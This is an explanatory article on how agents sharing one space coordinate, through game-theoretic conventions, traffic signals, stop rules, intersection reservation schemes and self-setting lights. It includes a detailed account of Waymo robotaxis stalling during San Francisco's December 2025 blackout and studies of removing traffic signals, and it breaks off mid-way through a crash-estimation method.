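# Explicit rules and emergent coordination among autonomous agents that share one environment

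## The problem of sharing one space, and the ways to solve it

When two cars reach an unmarked crossing at the same moment, only one can go first, and nothing at the crossing determines which. This is a simple coordination problem. Several agents want to use one space or resource, they can't all use it at once, and each has to choose without being sure what the others will choose. An agent here is anything that chooses its own actions in an environment it shares with others, such as a driver, a pedestrian, a driverless car, or one of several AI programs editing the same set of files.

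Any workable arrangement has to settle priority, the right to go first where two paths conflict. A central controller can do this. It is a single device, program or authority that decides for many agents who may act and when. Priority can also be settled by an explicit rule, an instruction, stated and known in advance, about what an agent must do in a given situation. Sometimes agents manage with neither, through emergent coordination, which is orderly joint behaviour that arises from their own interactions with no one directing it.

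### Two drivers and no rule

Suppose each driver can go or wait, and has to choose before seeing the other's choice. If one goes and the other waits, the first loses no time and the second loses 5 seconds. If both wait, each loses 10 seconds hesitating. If both go, they crash, which we count as a loss of 100 seconds for each.

| Cost to this driver | Other driver goes | Other driver waits |
|---|---|---|
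| **This driver goes** | 100 | 0 |
| **This driver waits** | 5 | 10 |

The numbers are only illustrative, and 100 seconds is far too low a figure for a crash. Game theorists usually call this kind of situation chicken, after the contest in which two motorists drive at each other and whoever swerves loses face. Merrick and Shafi (2013), in *A game theoretic framework for incentive-based models of intrinsic motivation*, reserve "chicken" for games in which swerving together is better than swerving alone. At the crossing, a driver who waits is much better off if the other one goes. Merrick and Shafi call that game Leader, a name that goes back to Rapoport (1967), in *Exploiter, leader, hero, and martyr*, and their examples are two pedestrians at a turnstile and two drivers at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge. Chicken is the more familiar name, and the two games have the same pattern of equilibria.

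A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. The crossing has two obvious equilibria: the first car goes and the second waits, or the reverse. Either would work, but each driver prefers the one in which they go first, and if nothing distinguishes the drivers, they have no way to pick.

There is also a third equilibrium, which treats the drivers alike. Say the other driver goes with probability *p*. Then going costs 100*p* on average, and waiting costs 5*p* + 10(1 − *p*), which comes to 10 − 5*p*. A driver has reason to leave the choice open only if the two costs are equal:

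100*p* = 10 − 5*p*, so *p* = 10/105, or about 0.095.

Each driver therefore goes a little less than one time in ten. Both go, and crash, in about 0.9% of meetings. In about 17%, one goes and the other waits, as they should. In the remaining 82%, both wait. Each driver loses about 9.5 seconds on average, while a driver who always gave way to someone who always went would lose only 5. Treating the drivers equally, with no way to tell them apart, leaves both worse off than a driver who always gives way.

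Most of that loss comes from hesitation, and crashes account for less than a second of it. Raising the penalty for a crash to 10,000 seconds lowers each driver's chance of going to about one in a thousand. Crashes then almost never happen, but the expected loss still rises towards 10 seconds because both drivers nearly always stop and wait for each other.

*Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, by the game theorist Robert Aumann (1987), proposes a reading in which every player picks a definite action rather than choosing at random, and the probabilities describe how unsure the *other* players are about it. On this reading, the 0.095 measures how unsure the drivers are about each other's actions. Two drivers who met every morning could reduce it by taking turns, but most people at a crossing are strangers.

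### What a traffic light adds

Now suppose a fair traffic light shows green to one car and red to the other, with each car equally likely to get green. If both drivers obey, they never crash, and each loses no time on green and 5 seconds on red, for an average of 2.5 seconds. No arrangement could do better in this game, because the two drivers together lose at least 5 seconds in every outcome.

The drivers also have their own reasons to obey the light, even without police to enforce it. A driver facing red expects the other car to go, so he would lose 100 by going and only 5 by waiting. A driver facing green expects the other car to wait, so he would lose nothing by going and 10 by waiting.

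Aumann introduced the general idea in 1974, and his later paper gives the definition used here. A random draw selects one combination of actions, and each player receives their own part as a suggestion. The arrangement is a correlated equilibrium if no player can expect to gain by departing from their suggestion while the others follow theirs. The light correlates the drivers' actions so that one goes while the other waits, which they couldn't do reliably by guessing independently.

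Aumann's version of chicken shows that the suggestions sometimes work better in private. His payoffs are points to win: 6 each if both yield, 7 for a player who dares while the other yields and gets 2, and 0 each if both dare. Without any signal, the symmetric equilibrium gives each player 4⅔ on average. A public coin toss between the two outcomes where only one player yields gives less, 4½. Now suppose a mediator picks one of the three crash-free outcomes with equal chance and tells each player only their own part. A player told to yield can't tell whether the other was told to yield or to dare. Yielding is then worth 4 on average and daring 3½, so the player yields, and the average payoff rises to 5. This wouldn't help drivers at a crossing, since both waiting is a bad outcome for them, but it shows that a controller can gain something by choosing what each agent knows.

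Without enforcement, a signal of this kind can only select among outcomes that the agents would accept anyway. Aumann's counterexample is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, so a player advised to cooperate always gains by ignoring the advice. A red light at an empty crossing has a milder form of the same weakness. With no other car in sight, a driver loses nothing by going, and one who stops does so out of habit or fear of a fine. The 2.5-second figure also leaves out the time drivers waste at a light on a fixed timer when no one is coming the other way.

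Forges and Ray (2024), in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*, review recent laboratory experiments in which a mediator recommends moves in a game, and report that a vast majority of subjects comply. They add that it is hard to tell why. Subjects may have worked out that complying benefits them, or they may just do what the experimenter's machine suggests. These two motives would lead to different behavior if the suggestions became bad.

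### Lewis on convention

Many crossings have no light, and drivers get through them in much less than 9.5 seconds by relying on expectations about each other. The standard account of how this works comes from the philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969), which *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes as arguably still the received view in philosophy.

Lewis wanted to explain how people can have conventions that they never agreed on. He began with coordination problems, in which the agents' interests mostly coincide and there is more than one good way to combine their actions. His test for a good combination is stricter than Nash's. In what he called a coordination equilibrium, nobody would have been better off if any *one* agent, themselves or someone else, had acted differently. "One goes, one waits" passes this test at the crossing because if either driver alone had acted differently,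 both would have lost time or crashed. The same pattern fails in chicken proper because the driver who swerves would have been better off if the other had swerved too.

A convention is a regularity that each agent follows because it expects the others to follow it. In Lewis's first definition, everyone conforms, everyone expects everyone else to conform, and everyone prefers to conform if the others do. His fuller version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out, adds that all this must be common knowledge (everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on) and that the convention must be arbitrary, meaning that some other regularity could have done the same job.

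His nicest example is from Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone company used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both parties rang back, they would block each other, and if neither did, the conversation was over. Residents came to expect the original caller to ring back while the other waited. Newcomers heard about this custom from others or picked it up themselves. It would have worked just as well for the person called to ring back, or the older of the two. The custom lasted about a decade, until the cut-offs ended. As at the crossing, one party had to go while the other held back.

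Lewis names agreement as one source of these expectations, and it is the strongest when agents can talk. Without an agreement, one option may stand out, or there may be a precedent. A precedent can be ambiguous. Suppose Ann rang Bob yesterday, the call was cut off, and Ann rang back. If Bob makes the call today and it is cut off again, "do what we did before" could mean that Ann rings back or that the original caller does. Precedent works only because people tend to notice the same similarities. The economist Robert Sugden thought that conventions spread from one setting to another in this way. Collins, in *Spontaneous order*, quotes him on a narrow bridge on his way to work, where he had to guess which of two oncoming drivers should give way.

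Lewis also saw that some equilibria require more confidence than others. At the crossing, going is worthwhile only if the driver puts the chance of the other car moving below the 9.5% derived earlier, so the driver must be more than 90% sure that it will wait. With the 10,000-second crash, the driver would have to be 99.9% sure. Waiting requires hardly any assurance. A convention about priority must therefore mainly reassure the agent who is supposed to go that the other will wait. The same is true of a traffic light, since a green is useful only to drivers who trust others to stop on red.

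Coordination can be harder in a large group, even when everyone would gain from it. Lewis imagines a millionaire who will share his fortune among a thousand men if all of them send him ten dollars. They almost certainly won't all do it, because each man needs to be sure that the other 999 will.

Conventions persist alongside laws, even when the laws appear to have replaced them. In *Spontaneous Order*, Sugden (1989) asks why British drivers keep left. The law requires it, but the same drivers break the laws on wearing seat belts and sounding horns at night, and even drunk drivers usually keep left. Lewis had similarly said that he would drive on the left in America if he expected everyone else to, regardless of the highway patrol. The fine for driving on the wrong side is small compared with the danger of oncoming traffic. *Toward an Austrian Theory of Social Institutions* (2019) describes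 driving on the right as both an explicit rule of law and an unconscious predisposition, and adds that the habit frees attention for other things.

Some philosophers, including Brian Skyrms and Peter Vanderschraaf, would widen Lewis's definition of "convention" to include correlated equilibria, so that stopping at a red light counts as one. Skyrms (2023) notes that some correlated conventions leave every party better off than any convention of Lewis's kind, and that people learn them in experiments. The wider definition seems right for traffic lights. The light is a piece of equipment, but drivers obey it because of how they expect others to respond to it.

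### How a norm differs

A norm is a shared expectation about how agents *ought* to act, usually backed by approval or sanctions. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, Cristina Bicchieri (2014) distinguishes norms from conventions by whether individual and group interests coincide. They coincide under a convention, such as driving on the correct side of the road. Someone who deviates mainly hurts themselves, so drivers comply without being scolded. Norms address situations where the two interests conflict. A driver who enters a junction with no room to leave it gains a few metres but blocks everybody else, so keeping the junction clear requires social disapproval.

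In Bicchieri's account, a norm of cooperation turns the prisoner's dilemma into a different game. Without the norm, each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does. Once players expect others to cooperate, and expect trouble if they don't cooperate themselves, cooperating becomes the best reply to cooperation. The new game has two equilibria, one in which everyone follows the norm and one in which nobody does, so the norm can collapse as well as hold.

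The boundary between conventions and norms is blurred, and priority at crossings is close to it. Bicchieri describes two parties who each prefer a different signalling code and settle on one of them. If the party who got its way then deviates, the other has made a sacrifice for nothing, and penalties start to seem reasonable. A driver who gives up 5 seconds to let someone through feels much the same when that person dawdles. Lewis expected conventions to turn into norms, because breaking one frustrates other people's preferences as well as one's own. Margaret Gilbert, one of his main critics, replied that this shows only a tendency, since rational agents could in principle keep up a convention without reproaching anyone for breaking it. That is probably rare among people, but software agents that follow a common protocol and cannot blame each other would be a fair example.

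### Who decides, and where expectations come from

Ways of sharing a space differ in who decides priority and in where the agents' expectations about each other come from. A central authority can decide for everybody, or each agent can decide for itself. The expectations can come from a written rule or from experience of how others behave. Either way of deciding can be combined with either source of expectations.

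| | Expectations rest mainly on a written rule | Expectations rest mainly on experience |
|---|---|---|
| **A centre decides** | Traffic light | Steward waving cars out of a field after a concert |
| **Each agent decides** | Four-way stop, roundabout | Shared space street, pavement crowd |

Explicit rules can coordinate traffic with or without a central controller. A traffic light controls when each driver can go, and the highway code defines what the colours mean. At an American four-way stop, every driver stops, the first to arrive goes first, and in a tie the car on the right has priority. These rules are also explicit, but each driver applies them by watching the other cars, and no one directs the traffic. The same is true of a modern roundabout, where drivers entering give way to those already on it.

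Shared space is a street design that removes most signals, signs, kerbs and markings so that users settle priority among themselves, as in the Dutch town of Drachten. It belongs in the bottom right of the table because users act mainly on what they see others do, although general traffic law still applies. Pedestrians on a crowded pavement rely even less on explicit rules. Nobody has written down who steps aside for whom, yet people routinely pass each other without instructions.

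Removing a traffic light takes away a central controller but leaves the written rules in place, unless someone repeals those too. If an intersection works well after its lights are removed, that is evidence about central control, but it may be little evidence about how drivers would behave without rules.

An explicit rule can work just as well without a central controller. If the two drivers at the unmarked crossing follow the rule "give way to the car on your right", one goes without waiting and the other waits 5 seconds. The average wait is 2.5 seconds, the same as with the light, and there is no equipment to install or break down. Both drivers do best to follow the rule, for the same reasons as before. However, each driver must be able to see the other car, judge correctly which one is on the right, and trust the other to know the rule. With a light, they only need to see the lamp and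 trust each other to obey it.

The rule also has a gap that a controller wouldn't have. If four cars arrive together, one from each side, every driver has a car on the right, so all four obey the rule and none of them moves. This is a deadlock, in which agents wait for each other in a circle and none can proceed. It lasts until a driver breaks the rule or waves another through.

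## Central allocation at intersections, and what happens when it fails

Unlike the light in the two-driver game, real traffic lights often make a car wait when nobody else is crossing. They are worth having when traffic is heavy, as simple arithmetic shows.

### How a signal divides up time

Suppose two single-lane, one-way streets cross at a signal and nobody turns. The signal's controller is a small computer in a roadside cabinet. It gives one street green, then amber, so that drivers too close to stop can carry on. It then holds both streets at red for a second or two while the last cars clear the junction. Repeating these steps for the other street completes one cycle.

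When a queue moves off, each lane discharges about 1,800 vehicles an hour, or one every 2 seconds. Part of the cycle goes to waste, though. The drivers at the front take a moment to react, and nobody should enter while both streets are red. If each changeover loses 5 seconds, a 60-second cycle loses 10 and leaves 50 seconds of useful green, enough for 25 cars. Over an hour, the crossing can serve

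1,800 × 50/60 = 1,500 vehicles.

The two streets share that total, so an even split gives each of them 750.

A longer cycle raises capacity because changeovers come less often. At 120 seconds the same sum gives 1,650 cars an hour. But drivers also wait longer. On nearly empty roads, a driver arriving at a random moment waits about 10 seconds on average with the 60-second cycle and about 18 with the 120-second one. In *Traffic Signal Settings* (1958), F. V. Webster worked out a compromise between capacity and waiting time, with a cycle of (1.5*L* + 5)/(1 − *Y*) seconds, where *L* is the time lost per cycle and *Y* is the combined traffic on the two streets as a fraction of 1,800 cars an hour. With 10 seconds lost and 1,200 cars an hour, the formula gives exactly 60 seconds.

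### The same crossing with stop signs

The *Highway Capacity Manual*, the standard handbook of American traffic engineers, gives departure headways for four-way stops. A departure headway is the time between one car leaving the stop line and the next car leaving the same line. In the 2000 edition, the basic headways are 3.9 seconds if nobody is waiting on the other three approaches, 5.8 if a car is waiting on one side, and 9.6 if cars are waiting on all three.

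When both of our streets have steady queues, each street releases a car every 5.8 seconds. Together they release about 1,240 cars an hour, compared with 1,500 with the light. The manual's delay formulas, applied to these headways with traffic split evenly, give the following averages.

| Cars an hour, both streets together | Average delay, four-way stop | Average delay, 60-second signal |
|---|---|---|
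| 200 | 8 s | 11 s |
| 600 | 11 s | 14 s |
| 900 | 17 s | 17 s |
| 1,100 | 31 s | 21 s |
| 1,300 | queue keeps growing | 29 s |

Up to about 900 cars an hour, stop signs delay drivers no more than a light does. Above that, they quickly become unable to keep up, and at 1,300 cars an hour the queue grows by about 60 cars every hour. Each changeover takes time, and stop signs require one for every car because each driver has to halt, look around and work out whose turn it is, while a light releases a dozen cars after each changeover.

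The difference is larger where two-way streets cross and cars are waiting on all four sides. Under the four-way stop rule, one car leaves each approach every 9.6 seconds, which makes 375 cars an hour per approach and 1,500 in total. A signal can give opposite approaches a green light at the same time, so it handles 3,000 cars an hour, still ignoring turns. If the signals fail on a busy evening, the busiest intersections can therefore lose half their capacity, even if every driver follows the four-way stop rule perfectly.

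### Booking a slot

Both methods leave the middle of the junction empty much of the time. A controller with each car's exact arrival time could do better by reserving the space for one car at a time.

Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone developed the best-known scheme of this kind in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (2008). A program called the intersection manager divides the junction into small tiles. An approaching driverless car sends a request with its expected arrival time, speed and route. The manager works out which tiles the car would occupy at each instant and checks them against its existing bookings. If they are all free, it reserves them and confirms; otherwise it refuses, and the car must slow down and send another request. No car may enter without a confirmed booking.

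*A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014) describes a rule that keeps queues from jamming. When the manager refuses a car, it records the car's distance and rejects requests from any farther away until it can confirm a booking. Without this limit, a car could book space that the car in front needed, then be unable to use it because the car in front was still in the way.

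Tiles are one way to divide the space. The survey *Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Intersection Management* (2020) also lists schemes that admit one vehicle at a time to the whole junction, schemes that reserve only the points where paths cross, and one that lets cars use the whole junction, including lanes meant for oncoming traffic, as long as they don't collide. In all of them, the controller keeps individual vehicles apart, whereas a traffic signal separates groups of vehicles.

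First come, first served is the simplest way to order bookings and requires the least information from drivers. *Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024) examines an alternative in which cars bid for slots at auction, so that drivers who value their time more get through sooner. The safety mechanisms stay the same when the policy changes, which shows that a central controller has to be built on some view of who deserves to go first.

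Serving cars strictly in order of arrival also wastes capacity, for the same reason that a four-way stop does. Suppose, for illustration, that a car needs a gap of 1.5 seconds behind another from its own street, but 3 seconds behind one from the cross street. If cars from the two streets alternate, one passes every 3 seconds, or 1,200 an hour. If the controller lets them through in batches of five from each street, each batch takes 9 seconds and the total rises to 2,000 an hour. *Revisiting Street Intersections Using Slot-Based Systems* (Tachet et al., 2016) makes this idea precise and compares a fair policy, which takes cars in order, with a batching policy, which groups cars from the same road. According to its calculations, moving from traffic lights to slots could double capacity and greatly reduce delay. Under batching, a few drivers wait while later arrivals on the other road go ahead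 of them.

Dresner and Stone's simulations also showed much shorter delays than with ordinary lights, provided that traffic was balanced and every vehicle was autonomous. The second condition is hard to meet, because a human driver can't promise to cross a tile at a given tenth of a second and a pedestrian can't send a request. Dresner and Stone therefore kept a conventional light for people and let driverless cars book whatever space was left. Guni Sharon and Stone (2017) later reported that the scheme offers little advantage over ordinary signals until about nine in ten vehicles are autonomous, and they designed a hybrid version to deliver the benefits earlier.

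### Signals that set themselves

Another approach keeps the lamps and the human drivers, and changes how the signals decide when to switch.

Carlos Gershenson (2005), in *Self-organizing Traffic Lights*, gave each simulated light a simple rule. While a street has a red light, the number of cars approaching or waiting is added to a running count at every time step. When the count reaches a threshold, the street gets green. The count rises slowly for a lone car, which gives other cars time to join it. It rises faster for a larger group, which often gets green before it has to stop. Groups therefore form and travel through one light after another with few stops. Further rules set a minimum green time and keep a light from cutting off the tail of a group. The lights send each other no messages, yet in Gershenson's simulations they did better than fixed timings.

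Stefan Lämmer and Dirk Helbing's *Self-control of traffic lights and vehicle flows in urban road networks* (2008) describes a method that controls each junction's lights using short-term traffic forecasts. The controller estimates how many cars it could clear from each approach and how long that would take, including the time lost in switching, and gives a green light to the approach with the best rate. A second rule takes over when any approach has waited too long. In heavy traffic each rule performs poorly alone. Always choosing the best rate can leave a side street waiting while its queue backs up into the next junction, and always serving the approach that has waited longest means switching too often. The combination did better than either rule, and green waves appeared along some routes without anyone planning them. In a later simulation of thirteen signalled junctions in Dresden, the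 method cut waiting by 56% for trams and buses and 36% for pedestrians, but only 9% for cars and lorries.

For drivers, a signal like this is still a central controller, and red still means stop. Across the city, though, coordination is emergent, because no single device sets the timings. A failed detector disrupts one junction and affects the others only indirectly.

| | Communication needed | What each agent must do | Share of vehicles that need equipment |
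|---|---|---|---|
| **Four-way stop** | Drivers can see each other | Halt, then take turns | None |
| **Fixed-time signal** | Drivers can see the lamp | Stop on red | None |
| **Self-setting signal** | The same, plus detectors for approaching cars | Stop on red | None |
| **Reservations** | A two-way link between the manager and each car | Arrive within the booked slot | About nine in ten |

The methods at the bottom of the table save the most time in simulations, but a component failure can also disrupt them more. If the manager at a reservation junction stops working, it can't confirm any reservations, so the cars need something else to follow. A similar problem occurred in San Francisco in December 2025, when a failure of ordinary traffic lights disrupted several hundred driverless cars.

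### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of its customers in the city. Many traffic lights went dark. California drivers are supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, which is a fallback rule that agents are meant to follow when the usual controller fails.

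Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had given its cars the same rule. Its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days later, reported that the cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But the cars could also send a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and they waited for an answer before moving. These requests piled up. Fortune (2025) reported that videos showed cars stopped with their hazard lights blinking, some in the middle of intersections, and that other drivers had to swerve around them.

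This account of the day relies on two documents filed with the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission. One is a response from the company, Waymo (2026). The other is SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which gives the views of the city's transport, police, fire and emergency departments. The mayor's text message comes from Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

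| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic lights fail |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a Waymo blocking traffic, and have to move it |
| 3:00 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5:00 pm | Confirmation requests climb well above their usual level |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo holds it up on the way; it arrives 40 minutes late |
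| 5:32 pm | The city sends crews to a fire near Grant Avenue and warns driverless car companies to avoid the area; a Waymo then blocks one of the fire units |
| 5:46 pm | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's chief executive about the blocked fire truck |
| 5:53 pm | A city dispatcher is still on hold with Waymo about the same car |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives the largest share of its reports about driverless cars |

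The reports peaked after Waymo stopped taking passengers. The cars still had to find somewhere to park or return to a depot, and the traffic lights were still out.

Waymo counted 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, a car could not go on without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both misreported the stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly twice the number of Waymo cars in the area. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Even if all of them had happened at dark signals, more than 5,000 of the crossings would have involved no long stop.

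The city's figures are smaller, but they give a better idea of the harm. SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymos blocked city buses or trams, delaying one by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. SFMTA thinks its staff underreported incidents because they had more urgent work.

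The two sides also disagree about how many cars first responders had to move by hand. Waymo knew of two, while the city's records show at least four. Waymo's claim that its cars had no notable problems at dark signals in the first few hours may be true, but firefighters found one in their way at 2:20 pm, and neither filing explains why it had stopped there.

### Two failures on one day

San Francisco's signals and Waymo's confirmation check were both central controllers, and they failed in different ways. The signals lost power. Drivers could replace them with a rule that needs no central controller, but that rule moves fewer cars, so there would have been some congestion even without Waymo. Police officers directed traffic at some intersections, restoring central control there. SFMTA concedes that it can't cleanly separate the effects of the outage from those of the stranded cars.

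By Waymo's own account, its check kept working but ran out of capacity. Several experts had told Axios for *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that the blackout might have cut the cellular links between the cars and their remote helpers. Waymo later described a surge in requests and slow replies, which doesn't fit a complete loss of contact. That is somewhat reassuring about the network but less so about the design, since an earthquake could cause the same surge and also take down the network.

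A check of this kind works well when doubtful cases arise independently. One car reaches an odd junction, a worker looks at the camera images and answers, and the next request comes from another place for another reason. In a blackout, hundreds of cars request confirmation for the same reason within the same few hours. Waymo said it had set up the confirmations "out of an abundance of caution" in its early days and found them adequate in smaller outages, but the fleet had since become too large for them.

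The number of intersections may not fully explain the backlog. KQED reported in March 2026 that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. Seven thousand crossings over eleven hours come to roughly 640 an hour. If every crossing had prompted one request, and only a third of the operators had been on shift, each would have received a request about every two minutes. That seems manageable, though the operators also had to cover other cities, and nobody outside the company knows how long a confirmation takes. The backlog more likely came from the peak after 5 pm and from delays that caused further delays. A car that waits too long for an answer blocks the cars behind it, which may then need help too.

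Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who works on automated driving, suggested something similar before most of these figures were public. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might need to free the cars in a particular order. He speculated, based on what he had observed elsewhere in the industry, that a system that handles each car's request separately, without accounting for how the cars obstruct one another, could turn a shortage of staff into spiralling delays.

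Smith's other criticism concerns what a car does while it waits. Under the usual engineering standard, a "level 4" vehicle must be able to bring itself to a safe state without a person's help, while a "level 3" vehicle may rely on a human to take over. He argues that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs in level 3. This is partly a dispute about labels, but it concerns the design choice that mattered most that evening, which was Waymo's decision to treat standing still as the safe response when a car was uncertain. Standing still is usually safe for one car at one crossing, but when many cars do it, they hold up everyone behind them, including the ambulance.

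Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Axios that the event was "not an edge case" because California loses power all the time. The safety researcher Philip Koopman called it a preview of an earthquake and wanted Waymo to hold mock disaster drills with city officials. Waymo called the event "novel" but told the regulator that it raised no safety or reliability issue that needed to be dealt with in the current rulemaking. Those claims are hard to reconcile, since a novel challenge on that scale would seem to give a regulator something to look into.

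### Repairs, inquiries and repeats

Waymo made two software changes that bear on the backlog. An alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so that they can act sooner. Staff can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which tells the cars there why the lights are off and reduces requests. An unlit signal alone gives a car little to go on, but knowing about the outage gives it good reason to apply the four-way stop rule without asking. The second change therefore returns the decision to the car, and the centre provides information instead of permission. This still requires a working data link and someone to notice the outage.

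The regulator questioned Waymo at a conference on 9 January 2026. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), Waymo's representative acknowledged there a "small number of instances" of stalled cars obstructing first responders. The company initially treated its stoppage figures as confidential and released them three weeks later. San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, joint exercises with city departments, and data on where cars stop and for how long.

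At a city hearing on 2 March, Waymo apologised for the disruption and for its poor communication. Its representatives said they had added staff for emergencies but couldn't say how many, and wouldn't commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" warnings into the cars' software. According to KQED, a state law taking effect by 1 July 2026 requires driverless car companies to connect first responders with a human within 30 seconds. The blackout can't fully explain the long holds in December, because during an earlier emergency, in June 2025, dispatchers had to call the same hotline five times and got a response only after the mayor sent a text.

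The next large jam came on 4 July 2026, without a blackout. After the fireworks, dozens of Waymos got stuck in heavy traffic in the Presidio, a large park in the north of the city, and some ran out of charge and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Lurie then wrote to California's transportation secretary asking for statewide standards. He cited reports that the manual overrides for public safety workers hadn't worked properly, and he connected the July jam with the December blackout. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes from the letter.

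A closer repeat came two weeks later, on the morning of 18 July, when another outage put out traffic lights in San Francisco. ABC7 San Francisco's *Thousands of customers in San Francisco without power, PG&E says* (2026) reported 120,938 residents affected at 10:10 am. About an hour and a half later, KTVU's *PG&E outage cuts power for thousands in San Francisco* (2026) reported just over 9,000 customers, perhaps because crews had restored most of the supply by then. ABC7's report doesn't mention Waymo. That is mildly encouraging for the new software, but a brief outage on a Saturday morning is a much easier test than one that lasts through the evening.

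The next failure came during a storm in November 2026. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reported that several Waymos couldn't get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams, and that the company paused its San Francisco service. Like the blackout, the flood caused the same problem for many cars at once. Waymo agreed to pause service before the next storm, according to St. Clair (2026), in *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*.

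Withdrawing the whole fleet, the bluntest form of central control, keeps the cars out of the way but also removes them when some people most need a ride. Smith told ABC7 San Francisco in July that restrictions during major events might work temporarily in some situations, but that a city still has to get its emergency room technicians to the hospital.

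## Replacing traffic signals with simpler rules

The San Francisco blackout took out traffic lights without warning. When a city removes a light on purpose, it can choose the junction and put up signs telling drivers what to do. "All-way stop" is a more general term for a four-way stop. At a two-way stop, only drivers on the smaller road stop, and they wait for a gap in the traffic on the larger one. British councils more often use give-way lines or small roundabouts.

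All of these are explicit rules, so most signal removals replace one explicit rule with another and test only whether drivers can manage without the central controller.

### Two kinds of stop sign

The Federal Highway Administration's *Criteria for Removing Traffic Signals* (1980) collected records from 31 local and state governments in the United States that had removed signals. Nearly all the usable cases were urban.

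| What replaced the signal | Urban intersections | Crashes a year before | Crashes a year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way stop | 191 | 2.46 | 2.38 |
| Two-way stop with a poor view from the side street (included above) | 15 | 2.03 | 4.85 |
| All-way stop | 26 | 1.70 | 0.68 |

Replacing signals with two-way stops barely changed the total number of crashes, but it changed the kinds of crash. Where the records gave the type of collision, rear-end crashes fell by 49%, presumably because drivers on the main road no longer had to brake for a red light. Right-angle crashes rose by 51%, since drivers on the side street now had to judge gaps in traffic. Crashes more than doubled at intersections where those drivers couldn't see far enough along the main road to do that.

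The all-way stops look much better, but cities had put them at quieter intersections, with about 480 vehicles in the busiest hour compared with 980 at the two-way stops. Traffic at the all-way stops was also more evenly divided between the two streets. The averages may make both kinds of sign look better than they are, because they cover only successful removals. Attempts failed at another 42 intersections, which presumably include any where a city put the light back after a run of crashes.

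The researchers had no measurements of delay, so they estimated it for a main road carrying 832 vehicles an hour and a side road carrying 150. The average delay was 13.9 seconds with a signal, 3.8 with a two-way stop and 14.7 with an all-way stop. The two-way stop saves time because most drivers don't have to slow down. The all-way stop saves no time and burns more fuel because every driver has to stop, but this may also explain why crashes fell.

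They also looked for what made some two-way conversions go better than others. Leaving out the intersections with poor views, they fitted this equation to 121 cases:

change in crashes a year = 0.952 + 0.130*H* − 0.556*B*

*B* is the number of crashes a year before the signal is removed. *H* is the number of busy hours a day, meaning hours in which traffic reaches at least 60% of the warrant, the level that would justify a new signal under US national guidelines. An intersection with no busy hours and 4 crashes a year should have about 1.3 fewer crashes after removal, while one with 8 busy hours and 1 crash a year should have about 1.4 more.

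The equation did well on 43 intersections that the researchers had set aside for testing. It predicted that crashes would fall at 16 of them, and they rose at only one of those 16. The effect of traffic makes sense because drivers leaving a side street find fewer gaps on a busier main road, but the effect of past crashes is harder to trust.

### Regression to the mean, and Philadelphia

Taken literally, the last term means that removing a signal helps most where crashes have been frequent. Some of this is probably regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high or low count to be followed by a more ordinary one. An intersection that averages two crashes a year in the long run will, by chance alone, have four or more in about one year in seven. If the city replaces the light after such a year, crashes will probably fall, as they probably would have with the light still in place.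 After an unusually quiet year, the same change would probably look harmful.

The Federal Highway Administration recognised this problem but thought it had little effect, because few of the intersections had extreme records. That seems to understate the effect. When a typical site has only two or three crashes a year and the records cover a year or two, luck can account for much of the difference between sites, even if none of them is extreme.

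Philadelphia provided a better test. According to *For a More Walkable City, Replace Signals with All-Way Stops* (Speck, 2018), the city removed 462 signals from 1978 onwards, after a state ruling against signals at junctions with little traffic. *Crash Reductions Related to Traffic Signal Removal in Philadelphia* (Persaud, Hauer and colleagues, 1997) studied intersections of one-way streets where all-way stops had replaced the lights. It used an empirical Bayes method to estimate how many crashes each intersection would have had, had it kept its signal.

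They first used a comparison group of signalled intersections to model the normal number of crashes for a given amount of traffic. For each converted intersection, they then combined the model's figure with the site's own record:

expected crashes = *w* × (model's figure) + (1 − *w*) × (site's own record)

The weight *w* is between 0 and 1. It is larger when similar intersections differ little from one another and when the site's record is short, because chance affects a short record more.

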